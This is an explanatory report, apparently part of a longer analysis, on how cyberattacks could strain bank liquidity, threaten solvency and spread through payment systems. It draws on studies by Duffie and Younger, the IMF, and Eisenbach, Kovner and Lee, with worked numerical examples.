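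Duffie and Younger argue that the run-off rates are too low for a cyber run. The order of the rates also looks wrong, because Duffie and Younger consider operational deposits the most exposed to a cyber run, yet these have the lower wholesale rate. A firm can't easily do without the account that pays its staff, so it is less likely to withdraw the money in an ordinary crisis, but it also has the most to lose if the account freezes. Duffie and Younger treat all wholesale deposits as at risk. In the third quarter of 2018, 12 US bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets each held more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits, of which nearly $1.8 trillion was operational.

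The 12 banks held high-quality liquid assets (HQLA) worth about 78 percent of those deposits. Reserves at the Federal Reserve, which are available the same day, covered 25 percent of the deposits. Treasury bonds and government-guaranteed mortgage securities covered about 37 percent, and the rest of the HQLA, largely other mortgage securities, covered about 15 percent. Duffie and Younger then ran three scenarios for an average "money-center" bank, one of the very large general banks.

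| Scenario | Wholesale deposits lost over 30 days | Lost on the first day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress as the LCR envisages it | 24% | 10% | Ample liquidity |
| Adverse cyber run | 50% | 20% | Ample liquidity |
| Severe cyber run | 75% | 30% | Moderate shortfall |

Deposits leave faster in the cyber scenarios than the totals suggest. In the severe scenario, 30 percent of deposits leave on the first day, 20 percent on the second, and 10 percent on each day from the third to the tenth. Those rates add up to more than 100 percent, so they only make sense as shares of the deposits still in the bank. On that reading, half the money has gone after three days and three-quarters after ten. In the adverse scenario, the outflows are mostly over within six days.

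Timing also accounts for the shortfall. The bank's liquid assets are worth slightly more than the 75 percent of deposits that eventually leave, but it can't turn all of them into cash soon enough. On the first day 30 percent of deposits leave, while reserves cover about 25 percent. Duffie and Younger assume the bank can sell $100 billion of Treasuries a day, with the cash arriving a day later, but only $9 billion a day of mortgage securities. In practice the bank could close the gap by borrowing against its securities, and the Federal Reserve would presumably lend to it too.

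Custody banks, which hold securities for investors, had less protection. Their HQLA covered about half of their wholesale deposits, and their reserves covered 17 percent. Duffie and Younger did not run the scenarios for custody banks, but these figures suggest that a typical one would run short on the first day of even the adverse scenario unless it borrowed.

Their overall conclusion is that large banks have enough liquidity to survive "even a relatively extreme cyber run". This is a fairly strong result for a single bank. It is weaker for the situation they describe elsewhere in the paper, in which a scare at one bank spreads to others. The whole Treasury market traded several hundred billion dollars a day, so four banks selling $100 billion each could take up most or all of a normal day's business. The calculation also leaves out any fall in prices from such sales. Repo lenders might refuse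 to deal with the bank at any price, however good its collateral, for fear that the attack would freeze their cash. Duffie and Younger call that a plausible risk in an extreme event, though not their base case. They also admit that the withdrawal rates are "highly conjectural", because no theory predicts how urgently people will run. (Their larger worry was that payments would slow down even if every big bank survived.)

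### What deposits did after real attacks

Barbosa and colleagues looked at how depositors have actually behaved, using quarterly data on US banks from 2014 to 2022. The IMF describes the method, called a local projection, in the chapter's annex. Leaving out some detail, the equation is

ln D(t+h) − ln D(t−1) = γ(h) × attack(t) + bank effect + quarter effect + controls

D is a bank's deposits, t is the quarter in which news of a malicious incident first appeared, and h is the number of quarters since then, from 0 to 8. The left side is roughly the percentage growth in deposits since just before the attack. The bank effect removes the bank's usual rate of growth, and the quarter effect removes anything that moved deposits at all banks at once. The controls are the bank's recent deposit growth and any attacks in the previous two quarters. The coefficient γ(h) is the difference the attack seems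 to make after h quarters. The economists estimate it separately for each h, so the effect can build up or fade in any pattern.

Researchers found modest and somewhat persistent deposit outflows after cyberattacks. At smaller banks (the bottom two-thirds by deposits), both retail and wholesale deposits were down by about 5 percent some six quarters after an attack. Attacks that affected more than 500 accounts or devices had modestly larger effects.

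The 5 percent is a shortfall relative to the growth the bank would otherwise have had. If deposits at similar banks grew by 8 percent over those six quarters, deposits at a bank that had been attacked would have grown by about 3 percent, so it would still have taken in more than it paid out. Even if deposits fell outright by 5 percent, the hypothetical bank would lose 4 of its 80 in deposits over a year and a half, and it has 20 in liquid assets to cover the loss.

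A slow decline like this is poor evidence for a sudden run, in which each withdrawal makes the next one more urgent. Here customers seem to leave gradually, or new ones fail to arrive, with no rush to withdraw before others do. The mix of depositors doesn't fit a cyber run well either. If fear of losing access drove the outflows, wholesale depositors should leave faster and in larger numbers than households, but the two groups eventually showed similar declines. Damage to the bank's reputation is a simpler explanation, which Barbosa and colleagues themselves offer for data breaches.

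The study is weak evidence against cyber runs, though. Malicious incidents occurred in only about 1 percent of the bank-quarters in the data, and presumably few of them stopped customers from making payments. Quarterly figures would also miss a short run, such as one in which a bank lost 15 percent of its deposits in a week and regained them by the end of the quarter.

In other American research, summarised in Elon University's *Elon research examines the financial fallout of bank data breaches*, Emily Wang found that insured deposits often dip in the quarter when a breach becomes public. Brokered deposits, large sums that banks obtain through intermediaries, also tend to fall, but about a year later. Insured depositors would get their money back if the bank failed, so they must be reacting to something other than the risk of insolvency, such as fear of fraud or of losing access. This supports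 one part of Duffie and Younger's argument, but not the part about large depositors moving first.

The evidence from 2026 is thin. Huynh, Yang and Phan find in *Ruffle feathers cyberattacks and local bank runs* that withdrawals from individual branches after cyberattacks are larger near the bank's headquarters and in counties with better media and digital connections, so how easily people hear about an attack seems to matter. Most American customers say they would switch banks after a major data breach, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026), but the deposit figures suggest that few do. If most customers left, deposits would fall by far more than 5 percent in six quarters. Changing banks is tedious, and most breaches are probably not what people think of as "major".

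### How much a large bank could lose

Barbosa and colleagues also asked what share of its deposits a bank would have to lose for its LCR to fall to the minimum of 100 percent. They called this share the reverse outflow rate.

Let R be the share of deposits that leaves. When depositors withdraw R × deposits, the bank pays them from its HQLA, which shrink by the same amount. The outflows in the bottom half of the ratio shrink too, because money that has already left can't leave again. They shrink by less, however, since regulators had assumed that only a fraction of those deposits, the run-off rate, would go. The LCR is 100 percent when the two halves are equal:

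HQLA − R × deposits = net outflows − R × run-off rate × deposits

Collecting the terms with R on one side gives

R = (HQLA − net outflows) ÷ (deposits × (1 − run-off rate))

For example, a bank with HQLA of 150, net outflows of 100, wholesale deposits of 200 and a run-off rate of 0.4 starts with an LCR of 150 percent. The formula gives R = 50 ÷ (200 × 0.6), or about 42 percent, which is a withdrawal of 83.3. Paying it out reduces HQLA to 66.7. It also reduces assumed outflows by 0.4 × 83.3 = 33.3, to 66.7, so the LCR falls to exactly 100 percent.

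The bank in this example still has 66.7 of liquid assets when it reaches the minimum. If nothing else drained its cash, it could keep paying depositors until it had lost 75 percent of its wholesale deposits. An LCR below 100 percent means that the bank could not cover another 30 days of assumed stress. The international standard allows banks to fall below the minimum during stress so that they can use their liquid assets in an emergency. However, depositors who learn that a bank has fallen below it may withdraw their money.

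The IMF calculated reverse outflow rates for 88 large banks worldwide, mostly using data for September 2023. (The chapter's main text gives the number as 80, the number of banks with data for that month.) About 20 percent of the banks would fall below a liquidity coverage ratio of 100 percent if they lost a quarter of their wholesale deposits, and about 60 percent would if they lost a quarter of their retail deposits.

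Much of the gap may come from the formula, so it doesn't establish that retail depositors are the greater danger. Regulators assume that very few retail deposits will leave, so the ratio's denominator hardly shrinks when they do. In the example, lowering the run-off rate from 40 percent to 5 and changing nothing else reduces the reverse outflow rate from 42 percent to 26. Many banks also have more retail deposits than wholesale ones, so a quarter of them is a larger sum. The calculation shows how much damage an outflow of a given size would do, not how likely it is. Losing 25 percent of retail deposits within a month would be extraordinary, whereas the LCR already assumes close to that loss for wholesale deposits.

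Barbosa and colleagues add that banks with low reverse outflow rates tend to have worse cybersecurity ratings. This combination is worrying, but the finding only compares medians among large banks, and the ratings reflect both a bank's exposure and its defenses.

Some of the method's assumptions favor banks. Only one class of deposits leaves at a time, the bank's expected cash inflows continue, and its securities sell at full value. In a serious cyber run, firms and households might withdraw their deposits at the same time, and Duffie and Younger expect customers to hesitate to send new money to a bank that might lock it up.

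### Have the liquidity rules been sufficient?

Barbosa and colleagues conclude that liquidity requirements appear to have been generally sufficient to deal with the outflows that followed cyberattacks. They also note, citing Duffie and Younger, that regulators did not design those requirements primarily for scenarios that include cyber incidents.

The two statements are compatible, but the conclusion is much less reassuring than it sounds. The outflows were about 5 percent over six quarters at smaller banks, and less elsewhere. Almost any bank could cope with that, whatever the rules, so the outflows barely tested the rules. In the United States, the LCR applies only to larger institutions, so it can't explain why the small banks in the study coped.

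In a severe incident, a bank can satisfy the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) and still be short of cash on the first morning, because the ratio covers a 30-day period. Regulators also assume that part of the bank's normal inflows will continue and that it can sell its securities and send the proceeds. It may be unable to do so if attackers have disabled its trading or payment systems, and holding more high-quality liquid assets would not restore those systems.

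The LCR can still help banks withstand a cyber run. Duffie and Younger's average bank got through the adverse scenario because it held so many liquid assets, and the LCR is one reason banks hold them. Barbosa and colleagues recommend that banks include cyberattacks in their liquidity stress scenarios. Economists have also questioned the rule for reasons unrelated to cyberattacks. Hanson, Ivashina, Nicolae and colleagues (2024) want to modify it so that banks have enough liquidity for a run on their uninsured deposits.

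### Fast runs with other causes

There has been no large cyber run to study, so Barbosa and colleagues cite a Bulgarian case as part of the limited evidence on how much money might leave a bank. On 27 June 2014, false emails and social media rumours suggested that First Investment Bank, the country's largest domestic bank, was short of cash. Retail depositors withdrew about 10 percent of their money. Bouveret, who also describes the case, notes that the authorities were then dealing with the collapse of another bank, so people were already nervous.

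Neither account of the run mentions damage to the bank's computers. Customers could use their accounts but feared the bank would run out of money. It was therefore an ordinary run that somebody started, or at least encouraged, electronically. The case still shows that household deposits can move quickly, which matters because regulators assume they hardly move. In the worked example with a run-off rate of 5 percent, losing 10 percent of deposits would lower the LCR from 150 to 131 percent. Two more outflows of the same size would bring it below 100 percent.

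The American bank runs of March 2023 were larger and better documented. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March, and the panic spread to other banks within hours. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner tracked the withdrawals using confidential records of individual payments at every US bank, which show money moving during the day instead of once a quarter. They looked for banks with outflows far beyond the normal range and, according to a summary of the paper, found 22 that suffered a run on 10 or 13 March. Wholesale depositors accounted for most of the outflows, and their withdrawals lasted only a few days.

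A study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, has similar findings for individual customers. Community Bankers of Washington reports that 74 percent of the top 0.5 percent of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank had left by 17 March, compared with 23 percent of the bottom fifth. PCBB (2026), which provides services to small banks, cautions that the failed banks' depositors were very different from those at most community banks.

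Cyberattacks did not cause any of these runs, but the runs make Duffie and Younger's scenarios easier to believe. Since March 2023, it no longer takes some imagination, as it did in 2019, to suppose that most of a bank's biggest depositors would leave within days.

In other respects the episode is less alarming. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days, and First Republic Bank failed on 1 May, but most of the 22 banks that suffered runs survived. Depositors were also somewhat selective. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a simulation study in which AI language models play the depositors, cites Cipriani and colleagues' finding that the runs came from a small number of large depositors and were associated with weak balance sheets. If people mostly abandon banks that already look weak, a sound bank might keep its depositors through a cyberattack. Duffie and Younger would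 reply that a bank's balance sheet doesn't matter to someone afraid of being locked out. The events of 2023 can't settle this, because losing access was not depositors' main worry then.

The longer record also suggests that large runs have become rare. According to *Failing Banks* (2025), a historical study of American bank failures, a quarter of the banks that failed before federal deposit insurance existed lost more than 20 percent of their deposits just before failing. Among banks that failed between 1993 and 2024, only 3 percent lost that much, and the average outflow was 2.5 percent. The study attributes this change to deposit insurance, which gives most customers little reason to withdraw. Insurance may do less to prevent a cyber run if depositors fear being unable to use their money for a week, because it only protects them from losing it.

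In Bulgaria, depositors had just watched another bank collapse, and in the United States they ran mainly on banks with weak finances. A cyberattack therefore seems most likely to cause a run at a bank that its depositors already doubt, or when depositors are worried about banks in general. The IMF's deposit study averages over good and bad years and over strong and weak banks, so it would not measure how much worse an attack is under those conditions.

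## When losses and forced sales threaten a bank's solvency

A cyber incident can threaten a bank's solvency in three ways. The incident can cost the bank more than its capital. It can also set off withdrawals that force the bank to sell assets at a loss until its capital is gone. Or it can damage the bank's records so badly that nobody can tell whether the bank is still solvent.

The IMF's May 2026 sentence about "extreme losses" seems to describe a direct loss, which is the least likely of these to cause a large bank to fail.

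### Can a direct loss exceed a bank's capital?

The IMF's 2024 chapter estimates that, in one year out of ten, the largest cyber loss at any financial firm in a country would reach about $2.2 billion. The table compares that loss with three hypothetical banks. Each has capital equal to 8 percent of its assets and earns 1 percent of its assets a year before tax. Real banks have different ratios, but the differences are too small to change the overall comparison.

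| Bank | Assets | Capital | Yearly profit | $2.2 billion loss as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | $3 trillion | $240 billion | $30 billion | 0.9% |
| Mid-sized | $100 billion | $8 billion | $1 billion | 28% |
| Small | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.05 billion | 550% |

The very large bank would earn back the loss in less than a month. Even a loss of $57 billion, the illustrative one-in-a-hundred-year figure for all firms, would take less than a quarter of its capital. The mid-sized bank would lose more than two years of profit but stay solvent.

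The loss is several times the small bank's capital and would bankrupt it, but it's hard to see how a bank that size could lose $2.2 billion, or 44 percent of its assets. More ordinary incidents are a better guide. Three-quarters of the losses in the IMF's data were below $2.8 million, or 0.7 percent of this bank's capital. The Cyentia Institute's figure for the worst one in twenty incidents, $32 million, is 8 percent of its capital.

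Regulators decide when to step in by comparing a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans in full and safe government bonds at little or nothing. International rules require core capital of at least 4.5 percent of that total, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent that a bank can use only if it accepts limits on dividends and bonuses. If the mid-sized bank has $60 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $4.2 billion of core capital to meet both requirements. The extreme loss would leave it with $5.8 billion.

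Barbosa and colleagues equate a $2.5 billion loss with about 800 percent of the average firm's operating income. That average is a poor guide to banks, because it is roughly $310 million a year, which the very large bank in the table earns in four days. Income is also the wrong measure for solvency. A loss of eight years' income takes a long time to earn back, but whether it bankrupts a firm depends on its capital.

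Actual thefts from banks have been much smaller. In February 2016 hackers used stolen credentials to send payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. They moved about $101 million out of its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which blocked another $850 million. According to Barbosa and colleagues, this is the largest known loss from an attack through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. If every order had gone through, the total would have equaled about 12 percent of the mid-sized bank's capital.

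Supervisors seem to see the danger similarly. A speech on the ECB's banking supervision website describes cyber risk as mostly a threat to banks' ability to keep services running, though it could also cause financial and reputational losses.

### What happened to Equifax

After its 2017 data breach, Equifax faced lawsuits and investigations, and in July 2019 it agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with American authorities. Moody's gave Equifax a negative outlook that year, warning that its credit rating might fall. A lower rating can make borrowing more expensive. Equifax survived and is still one of the main American credit bureaus.

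Equifax had time to deal with the breach. It settled almost two years later and could meet its costs out of several years of earnings. Its bondholders had to wait for their bonds to mature, even if they were nervous, and it had no depositors who could withdraw their money.

A bank with the same bill and negative outlook would have been in a weaker position than Equifax. Many corporate treasurers have rules about how much they may keep at a bank with a given rating, so a downgraded bank can lose deposits even if nobody thinks it will fail. The Equifax case is therefore good evidence that a cyber incident can damage a firm's credit standing, but it doesn't show much about how a bank would cope.

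### How forced sales use up capital

A bank can also lose its capital after an incident that costs it very little. Another hypothetical bank has more securities than the earlier ones and is funded only by deposits. An attack frightens its depositors, and the bank sells securities to pay them.

| Step | Assets | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Sells securities carried at 20 for 19 and pays out the cash | 80 | 73 | 7 |
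| Marks down 40 of its remaining securities by 5 percent | 78 | 73 | 5 |
| Pays 0.5 in direct costs of the incident | 77.5 | 73 | 4.5 |

The bank has lost 3.5, or 44 percent of its capital. The direct cost of the incident, 0.5, is a seventh of that. The largest part is the loss on the 40 in securities the bank did not sell, which are now valued at the price it accepted for the first 20. If prices had fallen by 12.5 percent instead of 5, the bank would have lost 2.5 on the sale and 5 on the remaining securities. With the direct cost, its losses would total 8, all of its capital.

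A fire sale that pushes prices down 5 percent would need securities with few buyers, or many banks selling at once. One bank's sales would hardly move the price of US Treasury bonds. The bank could also avoid selling by borrowing against its securities, from the market or the central bank, and would then lose only the 0.5 plus interest. Barbosa and colleagues don't estimate how far prices would have to fall for a run to make a bank insolvent.

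Rising interest rates can cause the same loss without a fire sale. When yields on new bonds rise, older bonds that pay less lose value. A bond with a duration of five years (roughly, the average wait for its payments) typically loses about 5 percent of its value when yields rise by one percentage point. A bank that bought such bonds before the rise has already suffered the economic loss, and a run forces it to recognize the loss in its accounts. This matters at the end of 2026 because long-term bond yields have risen considerably, as the ECB notes in its November review.

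The cause of a bank's losses affects whether a rescue works. Fire-sale prices recover once patient buyers return, so a loan that lets the bank wait preserves its capital. Losses from higher yields last until the bonds mature or yields fall again, which may take years.

### Securities at market value and at cost

The example assumes that the bank values its remaining securities at market prices. Accounting rules also let banks carry some bonds at cost if they intend to keep them until the borrower repays. The bank then ignores changes in the market price because it expects to be repaid in full.

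If the bank in the table carried the remaining 40 at cost, it would report capital of 6.5 instead of 4.5, but it would still lose the difference of 2 if it had to sell. Under American rules, selling some bonds carried at cost can also call into question whether the bank may keep carrying the others that way, so a small forced sale may oblige it to recognise losses on all of them.

Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known case. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of about $1.8 billion. It had roughly $16 billion of capital, so it could have survived that loss alone. But it carried most of its other bonds at cost, and the unreported losses on those were nearly as large as its capital. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money the next day.

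The loss that preceded the run was smaller than the IMF's extreme cyber loss. A loss of about $2 billion can apparently bring down a bank with several times that much capital if it prompts people to examine the rest of the balance sheet. This is the best argument for reading the IMF's sentence as a causal chain from extreme losses to funding strains. But it applies only to banks whose balance sheets have weaknesses that people haven't noticed. A cyber loss also reveals less than a bond sale does, because a ransom or a fine gives no information about the value of a bank's bonds.

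### How falling prices hurt other banks

Suppose a second bank, with no cyber trouble, also has assets of 100 and capital of 8. Its assets include 30 of the securities that the first bank is selling, carried at market value. When their price falls by 5 percent, the second bank loses 1.5, and its capital drops to 6.5. If it can't raise more capital, it has to shrink its assets from 98.5 to about 81 to bring capital back to 8 percent of assets. A loss of 1.5 therefore leads it to sell about 17 of assets, and those sales push prices down further.

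If this bank had carried the securities at cost, it would have reported no loss and had no reason to sell. Cost accounting therefore slows the spread of a fire sale, but it also lets unreported losses build up, and depositors may discover them later, all at once.

Other investors can add to the selling. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, pension funds and insurers have put more money into derivatives and hard-to-sell assets, and rely more on the same asset managers. This makes them more likely to sell at the same time. Higher yields also reduce the value of bonds as collateral, so a bank facing a run can borrow less against the same bonds.

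### When nobody can tell whether a bank is solvent

Unlike in the two cases above, it may be impossible for a while to work out whether a bank is solvent if attackers alter or destroy its records.

The mid-sized bank has $80 billion of loans, $20 billion of liquid assets and $8 billion of capital. Suppose that after an attack its managers can verify the total value of the loans only to within 10 percent. As far as they can tell, the bank's capital could be anywhere from zero to $16 billion. The bank has lost no money, and its borrowers still owe what they owed before the attack. But its managers can't prove that it is solvent, so a cautious depositor will treat it as possibly insolvent.

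Central bank lending, the usual remedy for a run, is also less effective here. Central banks normally lend against collateral to banks that are solvent but short of cash. If a bank's accounts are unreliable, the central bank can't readily tell whether it is solvent, and it will hesitate to accept loans as collateral if the records don't reliably show who owes how much. The bank could still borrow against government bonds if it can send the necessary instructions, because a securities depository keeps its own record of who owns them.

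The severity depends mostly on backups. If ransomware locks the records on Tuesday and the bank has a clean copy from Monday night, it needs to reconstruct one day of business, and its customers and other banks have records of many of those transactions. The damage is much worse if an attacker has been quietly changing balances for two months, because the backups then contain the false figures too.

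The nearest case in the chapter is milder. In May 2018 attackers hit 9,000 computers and 500 servers at Banco de Chile, obscuring a fraudulent transfer of $10 million. The bank disconnected workstations and suspended operations at 400 branches for two weeks to secure its accounts. The theft was trivial for a bank of that size, and its survival shows that a bank can get through a long disruption. But the attackers seem to have disabled machines without corrupting the accounts, and how depositors would react if nobody trusted a bank's accounts is still guesswork.

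### What capital rules and insurance can absorb

Regulators already require banks to hold capital against operational risk, including cyber risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed systems, human error, fraud and outside events. Barbosa and colleagues call these capital requirements significant but give no figures.

The international standard that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision finalised in 2017 gives a rough idea of how much capital banks must hold against operational losses. It applies rising rates to a measure of the bank's income called the business indicator: 12 percent of the first €1 billion, 15 percent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. Supervisors may then adjust the result for the bank's own losses over the previous ten years. Countries apply the standard differently, and many small banks follow simpler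 rules.

If the business indicator is 3 percent of assets and euros are treated as dollars, the mid-sized bank has an indicator of $3 billion. Its requirement is 0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = $0.42 billion, about a fifth of the IMF's extreme loss of $2.2 billion. For the very large bank, with an indicator of $90 billion, the same calculation gives a requirement of about $15 billion, seven times the extreme loss. The requirement alone therefore covers the extreme loss at the biggest banks, but a mid-sized bank would have to cover most of it with capital it holds for other reasons.

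This money is part of a bank's total capital requirement and has to cover lawsuits and rogue traders as well as cyberattacks. Capital can't restore a payment system, so Barbosa and colleagues consider the ability to keep critical services going as important as capital.

Insurance does much less to protect solvency. According to the 2024 chapter, about 60 percent of American cyber policies had limits below $1 million, and almost all had limits below $10 million. A $10 million policy would cover less than half a percent of a $2.2 billion loss. Allianz Commercial reported fewer large claims in 2025, and insurers tend to offer more cover after good years, so limits may have risen since then. But even a $100 million policy would cover less than 5 percent of that loss.

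These figures probably understate the cover that very large companies have, because these companies often combine policies from several insurers. But many policies exclude acts of war, and insurers may argue that this exclusion applies to attacks by governments. Claims also take time to settle, so insurance is little help to a bank that needs cash within days. Barbosa and colleagues add that ransomware cover could make ransoms easier to pay, and so make attacks more attractive.

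Insurance is still useful to the small bank in the table, but it protects banks mainly against incidents they would survive without it. Most ransomware attacks and malicious data breaches cost no more than $12 million, and a $10 million policy would pay for most of that.

### A cyber shock in bad times

So far every bank has started with capital of 8. After a recession or a fall in bond prices, many would have less.

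The IMF tests how far bank capital would fall in an adverse scenario in its Global Financial Stability Report. In the October 2026 edition, Vamvakidis and Wu report, banks with 22 percent of global banking assets would end the scenario with capital ratios below regulatory limits, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Banks worldwide remain resilient overall in the test, and those that fall below the limits would still be solvent, but with less capital than regulators require.

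The scenario is a general economic one. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the IMF at length, it combines a further rise in bond yields with an "AI-led correction" in markets. Vamvakidis and Wu list cyberattacks as a separate risk. The 22 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many banks a cyberattack would push below their limits.

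Some of the increase from 18 percent may come from differences between the two scenarios rather than from weaker banks. The IMF (2025) based the previous year's test on stagflation, a mixture of weak growth and high inflation, and specified paths for growth, unemployment, interest rates and the extra yield on corporate bonds. In October 2025 the IMF also said that the group of weak banks was smaller than two years before, so the increase follows an improvement.

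Other authorities are more reassuring about their own banks. The ECB says euro area banks have ample liquidity and capital well above requirements. According to Markets Media, all 32 large banks in the US Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test stayed above their minimum capital requirements in a hypothetical severe recession, with unemployment at 10 percent and house prices down by 30 percent. The IMF's analysis covers banks in many more countries and uses a different scenario, so these results don't contradict it.

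Earlier losses could leave some banks with little spare capital to absorb a cyber loss. The mid-sized bank needs $4.2 billion of capital to meet its requirement and its buffer. Starting from $8 billion, it could lose $3.8 billion to a cyber incident before falling short. If bad loans and falling bond prices have already reduced its capital to $4.5 billion, a cyber loss of just over $0.3 billion would take it below the $4.2 billion it needs. That is about twice the largest loss that the IMF expects at a financial firm in a median year. The full $2.2 billion loss would leave the bank barely solvent, with $2.3 billion of capital, and give its depositors good reason to withdraw their money.

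Capital ratios can also fall when banks lend more, because new loans add to risk-weighted assets while capital stays the same. The IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025) considers a scenario in which nonbank firms such as investment funds become riskier and draw all the credit that banks have promised them. Partly for this reason, regulatory capital ratios fall by more than one percentage point at banks holding about 10 percent of bank assets in the United States and 30 percent in Europe. Funds that fear losing access to their money in a cyber scare might draw on their credit lines in the same way.

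Barbosa and colleagues cite research suggesting that cyber risk may increase when financial conditions are poor. An attacker who wants to cause panic, and not just steal money, has an obvious reason to wait for such conditions. If cyber incidents and recessions were independent, a large cyber loss would rarely hit a weak bank in a bad year, because two independent one-in-ten-year events coincide about once a century and the loss would still have to fall on one of the weaker banks. One way to examine cyber losses and recessions together, described in the Bank for International Settlements' paper on cyber stress tests, is to include cyber losses in an ordinary financial stress test.

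## Payment and settlement failures that spread to other banks and markets

Banks pay each other throughout the day, and most use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. When a large bank stops paying, banks expecting its payments can run short of cash even though they were not attacked themselves. The damage depends on which institution has stopped paying and for how long, and very little on how much money that institution itself loses in the incident.

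### Institutions that nobody can quickly replace

Banks settle large payments by moving balances between the accounts they hold at the central bank. Only the central bank can change those balances, so a bank can't take this business to a competitor. The American system, Fedwire, carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018, according to *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

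A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a security or derivative and guarantees the trade to both. It also nets their trades, so if a dealer buys 100 units of a bond during the day and sells 97, only 3 have to change hands. Another clearing house could not take over the same day because it would not have the records of who owes what or the collateral that members have posted. Custody banks hold securities for funds and make payments on their behalf. A fund can in principle switch to another custody bank, but a large fund needs months to do so.

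Barbosa and colleagues find that a few banks dominate payments and custody, both within countries and worldwide. Fedwire is similarly concentrated, with five banks sending close to half of all payments by value. This concentration makes the system fragile, but it has been roughly stable since the 2010s, so it can't explain why the risk would be growing.

When banks can switch to another payment system, they may need far more cash to use it. CHIPS, a private American payment system, nets its members' payments against each other, and so does CLS, which settles foreign exchange trades. If either failed, banks could send the same payments through Fedwire, but they would have to send each one in full. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the additional payments would equal about three times the banks' daily reserves.

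Regulators want these infrastructures running again within two hours of even an extreme cyberattack. Barbosa and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 37 of them, some of which had no plan that would meet the target.

### How a bank that can receive but not send drains the others

A bank has to send the central bank an instruction to make a payment, but it can receive one without doing anything because the central bank adds the money to its account. A bank whose computers are down therefore keeps receiving money from others while paying nothing out. Eisenbach and colleagues call such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

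Suppose an attack prevents Bank A from sending the 25 it owes Bank B today. B holds 10 and owes 30 to Bank C. C holds 5 and owes 30 to other banks.

| Scenario | B receives from A | B pays C | C pays others | Total left unpaid by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A is down, B pays what it can | 0 | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| A is down, B keeps its cash | 0 | 0 | 5 | 80 |

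If B pays what it can, it ends the day 20 short and C ends it 15 short, though neither was attacked. Total unpaid obligations are then 60, including the original missing payment of 25.

The shortfall shrinks from 25 to 20 to 15 as it passes from one bank to the next, because B and C would each have had 5 to spare on a normal day. If every later bank also had 5 to spare, the third bank after C could pay in full. Larger cushions would stop the shortfall sooner. If B had started the day with 30, it would have paid C in full.

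B might instead keep its 10, since it doesn't know when A will pay or who else is in trouble. That is prudent for B but leaves C worse off, and the unpaid total rises to 80. The result is the same if B owes C a single payment of 30, because B normally can't send only a third of it.

None of these banks has lost any money. The missing 25 is in A's account, and A will pay once its computers work. If the central bank lends B 20 in the meantime, B and C can both pay in full, even while A's systems are still down.

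### Simulated attacks on the largest American banks

Eisenbach and colleagues used Fedwire records from 2018 to simulate a bank being unable to send payments. For each day, they deleted all payments sent by one of the five most active banks. They assumed that all other banks paid as they actually had, and calculated the reserves each would have held at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days.

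On average, 6 percent of banks were impaired, and they held about 38 percent of all bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. Their share of assets was high because the biggest banks mostly pay each other, so many of the impaired banks were very large. The published version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), reports a lower figure, estimating that 31 percent of the network would be impaired on average.

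"Impaired" is a strong word for a bank whose reserves are unusually low by its own standards. A bank that normally holds about 50 in reserves, with a standard deviation of 2, counts as impaired if its reserves fall to 45, although it still has 45 to spend. A drop of that size would probably get its treasurer's attention, but it doesn't show that the bank would miss a payment.

An attacker who chose the day carefully could do more harm. The impact was about 11 percent greater on days when payments are predictably heavy, such as month-ends, and about 25 percent greater on days when the attacked bank itself had a lot to pay. On the worst day of the year it was 63 percent greater, but to identify that day in advance, an attacker would need knowledge of other banks' payments that they are unlikely to have.

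In another version of the simulation, banks stop paying once their outflows for the day exceed their inflows by more than at any time in 2018. This hoarding hardly changes the number of impaired banks, but it holds back payments worth about 0.75 times America's daily GDP. Including the attacked bank's own missing payments, the total is more than 2.5 times daily GDP. Fedwire normally carries more than 30 times daily GDP, so the missing payments are less than a tenth of the usual total.

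The length of the disruption makes a bigger difference. The average shortfall across the system is $122 billion on the first day and reaches $1 trillion by the fifth, about 20 percent of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet in 2018. Eisenbach and colleagues take this as an indication of how much the Fed might have to lend if an attack destroyed the records a bank needs to make payments.

They also consider what would happen if the missing payments never arrived. The worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks would lose at least 37 percent of their tier-1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses first. This scenario is the closest the study comes to the IMF's "solvency concerns". It requires records so badly damaged that the money can't be traced, whereas in an ordinary outage the same banks would be paid late.

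Disabling small banks can also impair large ones. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, disabling a particular group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the top five banks. These groups contained 24 banks on average. When the American branches of foreign banks were included, many of which have few assets but send very large payments, such a group existed on 180 days. The economists chose these groups with hindsight, using payment records that no attacker would have. A simpler way to disable many banks at once is to attack a company that serves them all. In a simulated attack on one such provider with several large and medium-sized clients, the impaired banks held 60 percent of assets on average.

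### A real attack on a technology provider

These simulations leave out how people would respond. In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied the response to a real attack of this kind. They used confidential Federal Reserve data to examine a cyberattack that lasted several days and hit a company that more than 50 American banks and other institutions used to send their Fedwire payments. They don't name the company or give the date.

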